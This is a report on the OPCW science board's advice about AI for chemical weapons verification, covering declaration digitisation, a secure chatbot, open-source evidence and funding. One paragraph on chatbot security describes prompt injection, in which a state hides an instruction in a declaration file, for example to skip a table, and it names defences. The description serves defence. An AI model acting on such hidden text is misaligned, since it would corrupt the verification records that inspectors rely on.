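# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's advice on AI for chemical weapons verification and investigations

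## How the OPCW checks compliance and how its science board came to advise on AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham's *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, the OPCW has 193 member states and has verified the destruction of every stockpile they declared. Its staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, routinely check that states report their relevant chemicals and plants honestly. They also investigate what happened when someone alleges a chemical attack. The Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, advises the head of that staff, the Director-General, on science and technology. Since 2012, its advice has increasingly touched on data and artificial intelligence.

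That advice refers repeatedly to machine learning and large language models. Machine learning is software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A large language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from huge amounts of text and can read, translate, summarise and write it.

### Routine verification

Routine verification starts with declarations, in which each state formally reports any chemical weapons on its territory, its relevant industrial plants and its trade in certain chemicals. The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules, with the highest-risk ones in Schedule 1. Declarations also cover plants that make other organic chemicals above set thresholds. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, described this system to the Board's AI group in April 2025, in a talk that appears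 in the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025).

Staff then check each declaration for internal consistency and compare it with the state's declarations from earlier years. They also compare reported transfers across borders, and often find that the exporter's and importer's figures disagree.

The OPCW then inspects only a small proportion of declared facilities each year. Staff choose them by risk or at random, depending on the type of facility, and also consider the time since the last visit and geographical spread. Inspectors tour the site, check its records, ask for clarifications and write a factual report. Browne's division reviews the report and may ask the state for an explanation or a revised declaration.

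Designated Laboratories, which are national laboratories the OPCW has approved, support this work by analysing samples from its missions. Not every industrial inspection includes sampling. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2022), Browne told the Board that this sampling had lapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic and that the Secretariat was still working out how often to do it, given the cost and the agreements it needs from states.

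Better data tools might help the OPCW with mismatched trade figures, decades of old submissions and the loss of experience when staff reach the end of their limited tenure. Other weak points are not software problems. Browne said that almost a third of member states have yet to pass the national laws that the Convention requires, and that this causes significant underreporting, including by states with sizeable chemical industries. States also disagree about which chemicals and facilities they have to declare. A program that reads declarations will not find an undeclared plant unless it can compare them with another source of information. When members of the group asked about AI, Browne named two further obstacles: much of the data is classified, and states do not agree on how to define risk or use it in inspections.

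When the OPCW has reason to doubt a declaration, checking it can take years, as it has in Syria. The Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to establish whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised since 2014 remained open, and that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's programme. In January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages. Staff have scanned all the pages and are now reviewing them.

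Members of that team told the Board in 2022 that they read laboratory data alongside documents, interviews, photographs and videos, because a sample means little without its context. They had automated a few segments of the process, but thought full automation would be difficult given the breadth and sensitivity of the data. They also thought the work had to begin by hand to ensure accuracy.

### Investigations of alleged use

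The OPCW splits its investigation of alleged chemical attacks in Syria between two teams. One of them, the Fact-Finding Mission, establishes whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons. It interviews witnesses, visits sites, collects samples and objects, and asks governments for records. In late 2025, the mission was seeking military logs, flight records and other material, and preparing a report on 16 alleged incidents.

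The Investigation and Identification Team tries to identify the perpetrators of incidents in which chemical weapons were used or likely used. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe a conclusion. The Secretariat published the team's fifth report in January 2026. After some 21 months of work, the team had found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system near Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, within a forty-minute window, injuring 35 people. The Secretariat sent the report to the UN Secretary-General and to the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that supervises its work.

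The OPCW's power to name perpetrators rests on a decision that member states took in June 2018. The Director-General reads that decision as covering only Syria; for any other country, member states would have to make a new decision in each case. Outside Syria, the Secretariat needs a request before it can act. It has made three technical visits to Ukraine at Ukraine's request and confirmed that battlefield samples contained a riot control agent. On the allegations from Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council that he had no authority to act on his own initiative.

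Verification and investigations place different demands on an AI tool. If software wrongly flags a declaration, the result is usually an unnecessary query to a government. If it gives investigators a wrong answer about an attack, the error could become part of a public accusation. Software that is good enough to sort trade figures may therefore not be good enough to support a finding about who dropped a cylinder, even if both tasks use the same technique.

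### How the Board's advice reaches a decision

The OPCW's member states set the Board's terms in a decision, *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). The Director-General appoints the Board's 25 members from candidates nominated by governments, after consulting the member states and considering regional balance and range of expertise. Members serve as individuals for three years and may serve two terms in a row. Their task is to enable the Director-General to advise the member states, including by reporting on new technology that could be useful in verification. If the Director-General asks, they also assess the scientific merit of a method that the Secretariat uses or wants to use.

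The Director-General can set up a temporary working group to study questions that need more depth. A Board member chairs the group, and outside experts join it. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham, the Director-General and the chair draw up the group's questions, and the group meets several times over a fixed period, often two years, then reports its findings to the Board and the Director-General. Since 2011, subjects have included verification, biological toxins, investigative science (2018–2019) and chemical forensics (2024–2025). Chemical forensics examines what else is in a sample besides the agent, to learn how it was made or whether it matches another sample.

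The Secretariat can then act on advice that falls within its mandate and budget, but the member states decide on anything that would change the rules of verification. Nothing in the Board's terms obliges either of them to follow a recommendation. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif call the AI group's assessment purely scientific and technical, and leave the political considerations to the Director-General and the states.

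### From chemical databases to an AI group

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the AI group, traces the Board's interest in AI to 2012. That year, in a scientific report for the Convention's Third Review Conference, one of the periodic meetings at which states review the treaty, the Board noted that databases of chemicals were growing and that people were sharing them worldwide. Applications of AI came up at a workshop the Board held in Brazil in 2017. In 2018, the Board gave a section of its next review report to big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields.

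The follow-up came four years later, in June 2022, when the Board and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held a two-day workshop in The Hague on AI-assisted chemistry. Seven speakers from industry and universities covered drug discovery, agricultural chemistry and the planning of chemical reactions, so the workshop dealt mostly with AI's effects on chemistry and much less with how it could help inspectors. When the Board discussed the workshop at its next session, it focused on dual use, meaning research that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends.

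The emphasis shifted in 2023, when the Board's report for the Fifth Review Conference advised the OPCW to follow AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider its opportunities as well as its risks. At its May 2024 session, the Board went further and recommended a working group on AI (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General announced in July that he would create one. There was also an expert meeting in April and a conference in Rabat, Morocco, in October. The working group began work on 1 January 2025.

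### The AI group's year

The group had 15 members from 14 states, but only three sat on the Board. The other twelve came from universities, companies and the military, and included people from Google DeepMind and from Chemical.AI, a chemistry software firm. They brought knowledge the OPCW lacks, but this also meant that people from the AI industry were advising on whether the OPCW should use AI. The Board's terms partly address this problem by requiring rules for group members to disclose to the Director-General any activity that might affect their impartiality. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consultancy Accenture chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was her deputy.

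The members met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year. They heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, 10 from their own members and three from Secretariat staff. Four subgroups divided up the technical ground:

- planning and automating chemical synthesis
- curating and protecting data, and keeping it reliable
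- predicting chemical data and combining readings from several sensors
- simulation and training

Each subgroup examined what had newly become possible, what obstacles remained, and which non-technical factors might speed up or slow down adoption. The full group also had to identify which applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use. Members reached consensus on the findings and recommendations. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help merge contributions into draft text, but made the final decisions themselves.

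The group also assessed the misuse of AI in chemistry and concluded that some tools that speed up legitimate research could reduce the time and expertise needed to do harm. It advised the OPCW to keep watching the field and to work with member states on a list of warning signs.

The report makes 16 recommendations in five areas. In them, "human in the loop" means that a person checks and approves the AI system's output before anyone relies on it, and an "air-gapped" system has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

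| Area | Recommendations, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1. Keep tracking AI and its effects on the OPCW's work. 2. Follow automated laboratories and build the in-house skill to evaluate them. |
| Outreach and engagement | 3. Strengthen ties with outside bodies, including those working on AI ethics and safety. 4. Keep a list of vendors of AI software for planning chemical synthesis, and alert them to risks under the Convention. 5. Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers. 6. Develop indicators of AI misuse for national authorities. |
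| Verification | 7. Build or acquire a human-in-the-loop AI system for processing declarations. 8. Review verification practices for other places where AI could help, such as finding anomalies or analysing open-source data. 9. Evaluate, and where necessary develop, AI models that help detect and identify chemicals. |
| Organisational readiness and training | 10. Hire data scientists and software engineers. 11. Develop AI-supported virtual and augmented reality training for field staff. 12. Simulate chemical plants and incidents for training. 13. Build or acquire a secure, air-gapped chatbot for staff. 14. Explore AI tools for anticipating future chemical threats. |
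| Capacity building | 15. Run a programme for member states on AI, data management and safe use. 16. Pair states that have advanced AI capabilities with states that are still developing them. |

For declarations and the chatbot, the group tells the Secretariat to design or acquire a system and put it into use. For the rest of verification it asks for a review, and for chemical detection it asks for an evaluation first. This suggests the group is much less confident that those tools are ready.

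Investigations of alleged attacks get little direct attention. The recommendations mention the Office of Special Missions, which houses the Syria investigations, only as a recipient of training (number 11), although open-source analysis and better chemical identification would presumably help its investigators too.

The AI report went online in early March 2026. On 10 March the Director-General told the Executive Council that the Board still had to formally adopt it and that he then had to endorse it, but that he wanted states to have it as a basis for discussion. Eighteen delegations spoke on emerging technologies at that session, and the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists no decision under the item. One of them, the Delegation of India, asked for consultations among member states on how the recommendations would work in practice, what they would cost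 and how they might change the Secretariat's structure and priorities (*Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW*, 2026). It also wanted any use of AI to preserve human oversight and the integrity of verification.

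## AI for declarations, open-source information and digital evidence

The case for AI is strongest in the handling of declarations. About 90 states submit them, in any of the OPCW's six official languages, and they range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, including printed pages, handwriting and assorted electronic files, and staff have to type that information in by hand. The OPCW's AI group judged this process slow and prone to copying errors. It also noted that the archives hold unscanned paper records and older, poor-quality scans.

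The Secretariat therefore lacks structured data that a computer could search for inconsistencies or trends. Until it has the reading system in recommendation 7, it can do little of the anomaly detection suggested in recommendation 8.

### From paper to a searchable record

The proposed system would handle a declaration in five steps:

1. Software converts the paper or file into machine-readable text and keeps the original alongside it.
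2. The software translates the text into English, and a reviewer with professional command of both languages checks the translation.
3. It picks out the relevant entries, such as the chemical, the quantity and the trading partner, and puts each into its own field.
4. An expert compares the fields with the original, corrects any mistakes in the extraction and approves the record.
5. The approved record goes into a secure, searchable database.

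Translation may be the hardest step to check, because the same compound can have different names in different languages and naming systems.

The database would offer semantic search, which matches text by meaning instead of exact wording. A search for "organophosphorus chemical weapons" could find a passage about "nerve agents". This would help staff trace how a state has described its activities over nearly thirty years of submissions. Semantic search is less suitable for calculating totals, because it can miss relevant entries or return ones that are merely similar. To add up a year's trade in a chemical, staff would query the structured fields.

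The system would also log when each declaration arrived, when and how the software digitised it, who checked and approved the result, and who has opened it since. If a wrong figure turns up later, the log should show whether the software or the reviewer introduced it.

### The nuclear agency's model

The AI group took much of this design from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA also receives confidential reports from governments in many formats and languages. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA described its tools to the group in September 2025, in a talk covered in the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). One tool extracts data from reports, including those that arrive on paper, and a person verifies the result. Another, still in development, digitises complicated site maps. Schneeweiss thought AI was better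 suited to making easy tasks more efficient than to going beyond what people can do.

The IAEA keeps the content of each document exactly as the state declared it, including typing errors, inconsistencies and ambiguities. The OPCW's AI group wants the same rule for chemical declarations, to protect their legal integrity. The rule also matters because a language model generates likely text, so it may replace an odd figure with a plausible one, and the odd figure may be the one worth asking about in verification. The expert's edits in step 4 should bring the record closer to what the state wrote, even if the state was wrong.

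The IAEA's software also attaches a confidence score, which helps staff find discrepancies. Drawing on the IAEA's experience, the AI group proposed testing the OPCW's system on documents for which staff already know the right answers, and setting an error rate that would trigger a systematic review. The group advised starting with a closely supervised pilot on a small set of declarations.

The group did not set an acceptable error rate, but it would have to be very low for long declarations, because the expected number of wrong fields is the number of fields multiplied by the error rate. If each page had 20 fields, a 2,000-page declaration would have 40,000 fields and a half-page declaration would have 10.

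| Share of fields the software gets wrong | Wrong fields in a half-page declaration | Wrong fields in a 2,000-page declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 4 |

Even in the last row, if errors occur independently, the long declaration has only about a 2% chance of containing none.

Human review can remove many of these errors, but checking all 40,000 fields at ten seconds each would take about 111 hours. Checking only the 5% with the lowest confidence scores would take under six hours, but would miss any errors in the fields the software scored higher. The AI group wants an expert to be able to review and approve every record, though this does not determine how closely the expert reads each one. A pilot could count the errors that remain after review. It should also measure the error rate of the staff who now type in the data, since the software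 has to beat that rate.

### A mismatch between two states

The group expects the system to help staff find mismatched transfers. In an invented example, State A declares that it exported 120 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to State B last year, and State B declares that it imported 96 tonnes from State A. Once both figures are in a database, a simple comparison rule will flag the 24-tonne gap without AI.

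A staff member then opens the two original pages to check that the software read the numbers correctly. If it did, State A may have counted all 120 tonnes of a solution that was 80% chemical, while State B counted only the 96 tonnes of chemical in it. Or a last shipment of 24 tonnes may have left State A in December and reached State B in January. Both explanations fit the figures exactly, so the staff member has to ask the two governments about concentrations and shipping dates. The gap becomes a serious concern only if they cannot account for it.

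Most of the benefit comes from having the data in a usable form. Software can find more mismatches than staff could by hand, but someone still has to resolve each one. A system that flags thousands of small differences could leave the Secretariat with more work than before, so staff would need to decide which differences are large enough to pursue.

### A chatbot for confidential work

Recommendation 13 is for a general-purpose chatbot that would translate and summarise documents, draft reports and emails, and answer questions about documents that staff give it. Inspectors could use it to look up how a device works or how a chemical process runs. The OPCW's AI group had a working example, ChatSG, which the IAEA built for its own secure network. The group wants people to validate the chatbot's output before they use it. An inspector in the field may have little time for that, so the chatbot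 should probably show the manual page that each answer is based on.

The OPCW already keeps sensitive information from states on an air-gapped system, and its AI group wants any AI that processes this information to run there too, preferably on the organisation's own premises or in a highly secure private cloud. Most leading commercial models are offered as online services, which an air-gapped computer cannot reach. The Secretariat would therefore have to use an open-weight model, which its developer lets others download and run, or persuade a company to install its model on the OPCW's machines. It would also have to buy the hardware and bring in every update by hand. Some member states may also distrust a model made by a rival state's companies. The AI group advised training procurement staff to ask vendors where a tool's training data came from.

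The group identified three security risks with large language models: data leakage, prompt injection and model theft. An air gap only partly addresses these risks.

Data leakage is the accidental disclosure of confidential information in a model's answers. The group's main remedy is an air gap, which stops an outside company from receiving the OPCW's data. But a chatbot with access to every declaration could still reveal one state's production figures to an employee who isn't authorized to see them. To prevent that, the system would have to check each user's permissions before it retrieves a document. The group also calls for access controls based on a person's role, which matter as much for the chatbot as the air gap does.

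In a prompt injection attack, someone gives the model text that overrides its instructions. The text can arrive inside a document, so the attacker does not need a network connection. This matters for the OPCW because the states it checks write the documents that the model would read. A state could, for example, hide an instruction to skip a table in an electronic file. The group recommends screening inputs and monitoring the system continuously. The expert's comparison with the original also helps defend against such attacks, if the expert checks the whole document and not just the fields the software filled in.

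Model theft means copying the model itself. If the Secretariat uses a model that anyone can download, a thief gains little. The danger is greater if staff have trained the model further on confidential declarations, because it may then reproduce parts of them. The group recommends strong authentication and encryption. The Secretariat could also reduce the risk by keeping declarations out of the training data and having the system retrieve them when a query requires them.

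### Would the EU call these systems high-risk?

The OPCW's AI group wrote that any AI system the OPCW deploys, including the declaration reader and the chatbot, would count as "high-risk" under major regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act. Its reasons were that the data are confidential, verification decisions are important and errors could do damage. It cited an online summary of the Act.

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 does not support so broad a statement. It classifies systems mainly by their use. Apart from certain regulated products, its high-risk category covers listed uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Checking compliance with an arms control treaty is not listed, and handling confidential government data does not by itself make a system high-risk. Even for listed uses,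 the Act exempts many systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Examples in its preamble include software that turns unstructured data into structured data and software that translates initial documents, which is most of what the declaration reader would do.

A tool that helped investigators judge whether evidence of an attack was reliable would come closer to the uses listed in the Act. The Act lists systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, but only those used by law enforcement authorities or by others acting for or supporting them. The OPCW is not a law enforcement authority, and the EU probably could not enforce the Act against a treaty organisation with legal immunity in its host country.

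The OPCW could still choose to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and the group has good reasons for caution. The group also proposed its own principles: experts should make the final decision, someone should be accountable for every action that AI assists, and the Secretariat should tell states how it uses AI. Any system would in any case have to comply with the Convention's confidentiality annex, which binds the OPCW directly.

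### Open-source material

The Board's fullest advice on open-source and digital evidence is in the December 2019 final report of its working group on investigative science. The group, chaired by Veronica Borrett, met five times between February 2018 and November 2019 and heard more than 100 briefings. Its final report appears in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Ninth Session* (2020) and contains 36 recommendations, including one for further work on tracing the origin of chemical samples. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-Ninth Session* (2020), the Director-General said he expected staff to explore how to implement the recommendations where possible.

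None of the 36 recommendations mentions AI, but many concern material that AI can now process. Investigators often cannot reach the site of an alleged attack, or reach it late, and have to rely on things that other people collected. These include witness statements, social media posts, photographs and videos. The group listed the skills that the Secretariat might need for this work, among them:

- authenticating images, reading their metadata (the details a device stores with a file, such as time and place) and matching them with other images
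- examining files for signs of tampering, concealment or destruction
- tracing the sources of social media posts and following trends
- analysing documents and other very large collections of data
- recognising faces and voices, including voices in radio messages and video clips

The group wanted investigators to combine these kinds of data to find links between events, suggest new explanations and test the ones they already had. Data mining could help most with this work. Software could group hundreds of videos by place and time, or find the same vehicle in several of them, and investigators could then examine the results. The group also advised the Secretariat to keep strengthening its ties with outside specialists who can find relevant open-source information and evaluate whether it is authentic.

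The group also recommended using commercial satellite images and drones to learn about a site before anyone enters it. Its briefings also covered using satellite images to examine past events and monitor sites over time.

By comparison, the OPCW's AI group said little about open-source data beyond listing it in recommendation 8. Its main example is using satellite images to assess terrain and access before a mission. This would make inspectors safer, and it is a sensible place to start because they will find out on arrival if the software misjudged a road. But this example leaves out most of what the earlier group had in mind, including authenticating material that might support a finding.

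Schneeweiss told the OPCW's AI group that IAEA staff already use AI every day to transcribe, translate, sort and prioritise open-source information. The agency is also building prototypes that detect building outlines and changes to infrastructure in satellite images. A similar tool could help the OPCW check declarations, for example by detecting a new building at a plant that the state describes as unchanged. It could not show what happens inside the building, and chemical plants have many ordinary reasons to expand, but it could help staff decide what to ask.

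### Keeping evidence usable

The findings of an investigation may go to the UN Security Council or a court, so the OPCW's investigative science group paid close attention to how the Secretariat stores its evidence. It recommended a permanent system for managing information from investigations, so that staff do not have to build a new one each time. The group said the system should not depend on particular hardware or software, and that the Secretariat should consider sharing tools with a UN body that already runs a similar system. It cited Hansken, the Netherlands Forensic Institute's platform for searching digital evidence, as an example. Hansken's operators can let investigators search many cases at once or limit them to one.

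The group also wanted the Secretariat to keep this information completely separate from routine verification data. That advice conflicts with the most convenient way to build the new AI tools, which would be to put everything in one database with one chatbot. Separation protects sensitive evidence, but it can also hide the kind of connections that the team checking Syria's declaration looks for. The Secretariat could perhaps run the same software on two separate systems and let a few authorised staff compare the results. The papers that Syria handed over in January 2026 would be a natural test for software that reads and translates documents, but the Secretariat would first have to decide whether to keep them with the routine verification data.

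Investigators need to be able to show who handled each item of evidence, when, where and why. The group cited European guidelines under which every exhibit gets a unique code. Data copied from a phone would have their own code, linked to the phone's. The group suggested that the Secretariat consider electronic tags for physical samples and a blockchain for the records. A blockchain is a shared log in which each new entry depends on the ones before it, so later changes to an old entry can be detected.

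### Fabricated images and video

Investigators can use a secure log to show that a video has not changed since they registered it, but not that it was genuine to begin with. This matters more now than it did in 2019, because AI can produce realistic footage of an event that never happened. An examiner may find no signs of editing in such footage, because there was no original to edit.

In September 2025, members of the OPCW's AI group noted that people could use AI to generate misleading synthetic data, but none of the group's 16 recommendations covers authenticating images or video. Recommendation 6 lists four possible signs of AI misuse, all of which concern chemicals or suspicious use of software rather than false evidence.

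Earlier advice from the OPCW's investigative science group remains useful here. The group recommended cameras and phone applications that record the time and location of an image as someone takes it, so that people outside the OPCW could collect material in a form that investigators can verify. This is probably a better defence than software that tries to spot fakes afterwards, since the makers of fakes can keep adjusting their work until it passes. However, someone can still stage a scene or point a trusted camera at a screen, and the method doesn't help verify footage that witnesses have already posted online, where platforms have often removed the metadata.

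Investigators have to look for independent support for that footage. They can compare it with satellite images, weather records, other people's recordings, witness accounts and chemical samples. A forger may be able to make one convincing video but would find it much harder to make all of these agree. The same comparisons help when a government dismisses genuine footage as AI-generated.

Investigators would also need to keep their AI tools from altering the evidence. The group's rule was to preserve digital evidence in its most original form. Under that rule, software that sharpens a blurred image or transcribes an interview should work on a copy, and the case file should label the result as software output. Sharpening needs particular care because an AI tool can add detail that the camera didn't record.

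## What the Secretariat has adopted

So far the Secretariat has done more to teach governments about AI than to use it in its own verification work. By early December 2026 it had run workshops on AI for member states and commissioned four research projects. There is no known public record of staff using AI to read declarations, search open-source information or analyse samples. They may have run trials without announcing them, since much of the data is confidential.

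In September 2025, the Secretariat described its activities and plans in the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), before the AI group made its recommendations in March 2026.

| Measure | Status | Dated record |
|---|---|---|
| AI workshops for member states | In use since June 2025 | OPCW, September 2025 |
| AI Research Challenge | Four projects commissioned | OPCW, September 2025 |
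| AI review of draft national laws | Under examination | OPCW, September 2025 |
| AI-assisted virtual reality for first responders and hospitals | Planned, if resources allow | OPCW, September 2025 |
| Declarations system and chatbot (7 and 13) | Recommended | OPCW, March 2026 |
| AI specialists on the staff (10) | Recommended | OPCW, March 2026 |
| Simulated training for inspectors (11 and 12) | Recommended | OPCW, March 2026 |
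| Pairing of states (16) | Recommended | OPCW, March 2026 |

### From expert meetings to training

The OPCW began by asking outsiders what AI could do. On 22 and 23 April 2024, the Director-General met ten external experts in The Hague, including two Board members. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental consortium on AI and existential risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the organisations that took part. In October, Morocco and the OPCW held a three-day conference in Rabat with 190 participants representing 46 member states, just under a quarter of the membership.

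From 17 to 20 June 2025, the Secretariat and China ran a workshop in Shanghai. The Director-General described it in a March 2026 note to the Executive Council (OPCW (2026)) as the OPCW's first training programme dedicated to AI. The 39 participants, from 28 member states, heard 13 presentations and visited a chemical industrial park and a university. They worried about data privacy, malfunctioning AI and a widening gap between countries, but also recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own work. AI was still a small part of what the Secretariat taught in 2025, when it held 37 courses and events on the peaceful uses of chemistry for more than 700 people.

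The Secretariat promised to repeat the AI workshop every year and to add an AI module to other courses. China hosted a second AI workshop in Hangzhou from 1 to 4 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026), the workshop drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries and included tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined problem. Xie Yuansheng, a Chinese vice minister, offered to work with other countries on "AI public goods" for the chemical weapons ban. Xinhua gave no details of these goods and reported no decisions by the participants. In June, the OPCW's annual Seoul workshop on the peaceful uses of chemistry had focused on AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

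These workshops cover part of recommendation 15, which asks for a training programme for member states. The AI group also wants governments to learn how to recognise misuse, decide who may see which chemical data, and use simulations to prepare for emergencies. A better measure of the training than attendance would be whether participating states later submit declarations with fewer errors or set up new data controls.

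Recommendation 16 would go further by pairing states. The Secretariat would arrange the partnerships, and the partners would share training, technical help and good practice. No pairings are publicly known. The scheme could spread skills faster than an annual workshop, but it would also give the stronger partner influence. The organisers in Shanghai used Chinese regulation and practice as their examples, and the event served partly to showcase the host country's methods. That does little harm at a four-day event, but a state that builds its reporting system around one partner's software may find it hard to switch. The Secretariat would therefore do well to insist on data formats that any supplier's software can read.

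### The AI Research Challenge

The Secretariat launched the AI Research Challenge in July 2024, with British support, to find uses of AI that would benefit the OPCW. A technical evaluation team chose four projects. Three of them work partly or wholly on identifying chemicals or comparing samples, and the other collects data for analysis and mission planning:

- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory set out to find distinctive chemical signatures in mass spectra, the patterns an instrument records when it sorts a substance's fragments by mass. *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025) gives the purpose as comparing samples of chemical warfare agents.
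- The Dutch research organisation TNO worked on recognising scheduled chemicals automatically and extracting clues to where a sample came from, according to *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025).
- The Korea Military Academy's project, the subject of *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025), was to gather data on one family of chemicals for laboratory analysis and for planning field missions.
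- The University of Alberta in Canada used chemical language models, which treat molecules somewhat as other models treat text. *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025) describes the intended product as a reference library for identifying known and unknown agents.

The teams were to work throughout 2025 and deliver final reports by the end of the year, after which the Secretariat would decide which ideas to pursue. No published results have been found, nor any record of what the Secretariat decided or how much money each team received. The AI group, which was finishing its own work as the reports fell due, wrote in March 2026 only that the Challenge's outcomes "may provide useful inputs" when the Secretariat evaluates AI for detecting chemicals.

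The Secretariat may have good reasons to publish little. A library that helps inspectors recognise unfamiliar toxic compounds could also help someone searching for such compounds. But the Secretariat could publish error rates without releasing the underlying data.

Those error rates would matter most for the British and Dutch projects, because investigators could use their tools to link an attack to a stockpile. Using open data let the British team work without access to confidential files, but good results on such data might not carry over to a degraded sample from an attack site. A convincing trial would give the software pairs of samples it has never seen, some from the same source and some not, and count how often it wrongly reports a match. The Secretariat's stated aim for the projects was to demonstrate that AI was technically feasible for its work, a much lower standard than showing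 that a tool is fit for casework.

### Staff and simulated training

The Secretariat is not known to have hired any data scientists or software engineers in response to recommendation 10. Hiring them would make it less dependent on outsiders, a goal that Hotchkiss and Mousannif named in their April 2026 presentation. Without such staff, it would have to rely on a vendor's account of how well its product works.

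The OPCW probably has to hire specialists before it contracts for the larger systems, because someone has to write the specification, prepare the test documents and judge the results before a contract is worth signing. Its limits on tenure make this harder, since a specialist who builds a system may leave while inspectors still depend on it.

Recommendation 11 proposes AI-supported extended reality training for inspectors and staff of the Office of Special Missions. Extended reality covers virtual reality and displays that add digital objects to a real scene. An inspector might wear real protective equipment and carry a real detector while walking through a simulated plant. The software would introduce unexpected events, such as a leak or an uncooperative manager, and assess how the inspector responds. Instructors could design their own scenarios and step in at any point, and the system would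 work offline. The Secretariat could also use the simulations in recommendation 12 to train robots and drones.

A simulator could let inspectors practise rare and dangerous situations safely. But if it is convincing and wrong, it could mislead them about, for example, how a detector behaves in heavy rain. The AI group wants the Secretariat to begin with a detailed analysis of scenarios and users' needs. A sensible next step would be to train one group in the simulator and another by existing methods, then give both the same physical exercise.

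In September 2025, the Secretariat said it would "endeavour" to include AI-assisted virtual reality simulations in its courses for first responders and hospitals in member states, if it has the facilities and money. No trial of virtual reality with its own inspectors is publicly known.

### Checking draft laws

The Secretariat is also examining whether AI could compare states' draft laws with the basic legal measures the Convention requires. This would be a fairly safe way to experiment with AI, because a draft law is usually much less sensitive than a declaration, the requirements are known, and a lawyer can check the software's answer against the text.

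The benefit may be small, however. As of early 2026, 131 of the 193 member states had reported laws covering all the basic measures. Another 36 had reported partial coverage, and 26 had reported no such law or sent no information. Yet the Secretariat received only five drafts to review in 2025. Reading them faster would save some staff time but do little for states that have not produced a draft.

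Political attention may do more. In July 2025, a Marshall Islands delegation that included three members of parliament came to The Hague for meetings and advice on the country's bill. The country adopted the law in September. AI might help more if governments with few lawyers could use it to write a first draft to bring to the Secretariat.

### Who has to decide

According to the OPCW, the Board was scheduled to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026 and could have adopted the AI report then. No record has been found that the Board adopted the report or that the Director-General endorsed it.

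Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, has since become Director-General of the OPCW, so any decision on the report may now fall to someone who did not commission it.

States also adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027 before they had the advice. The OPCW (2025) decision is dated 25 November 2025, more than three months before the AI report came out. The budget may contain some money for AI, but states could not have based it on the report's final recommendations. Unless they revise the 2027 figures, larger projects will have to draw on existing funds or voluntary contributions.

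### The money runs short

Existing funds are now in doubt. Reuters reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full 2026 contribution. Dallafior told member states on 23 November that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), put the unpaid sum at about €20 million and reported that she had told all parts of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while they took stock and reviewed their 2027 plans. The shortage could interrupt the destruction of munitions in Syria. It is unclear whether the pause covers office projects such as new software.

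The United States has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) warned in October in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. This matters to the AI work in particular because the United States and the European Union paid for the AI group's activities.

A team of five AI specialists would cost only €750,000 a year, or about 0.9% of the annual budget, if each cost €150,000 including overheads. But the AI group warned that similar systems elsewhere had needed substantial investment at the start to prepare data, develop checks and train staff. Even modest spending on software would be hard to defend while inspectors are staying at home.

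Software that finds suspicious declarations is also much less useful if nobody can follow up on them. In March 2026, before the crisis became acute, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported restoring industry inspections to 241 and paying for more of the Syria missions from the regular budget.

Voluntary contributions could fill some gaps. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists a March 2026 press release about a contribution of €83,000 from South Korea and another about nearly €200,000 from Japan. Neither contribution was specifically for AI. Together they are less than 2% of the shortfall, but the same amount could pay for a useful pilot.

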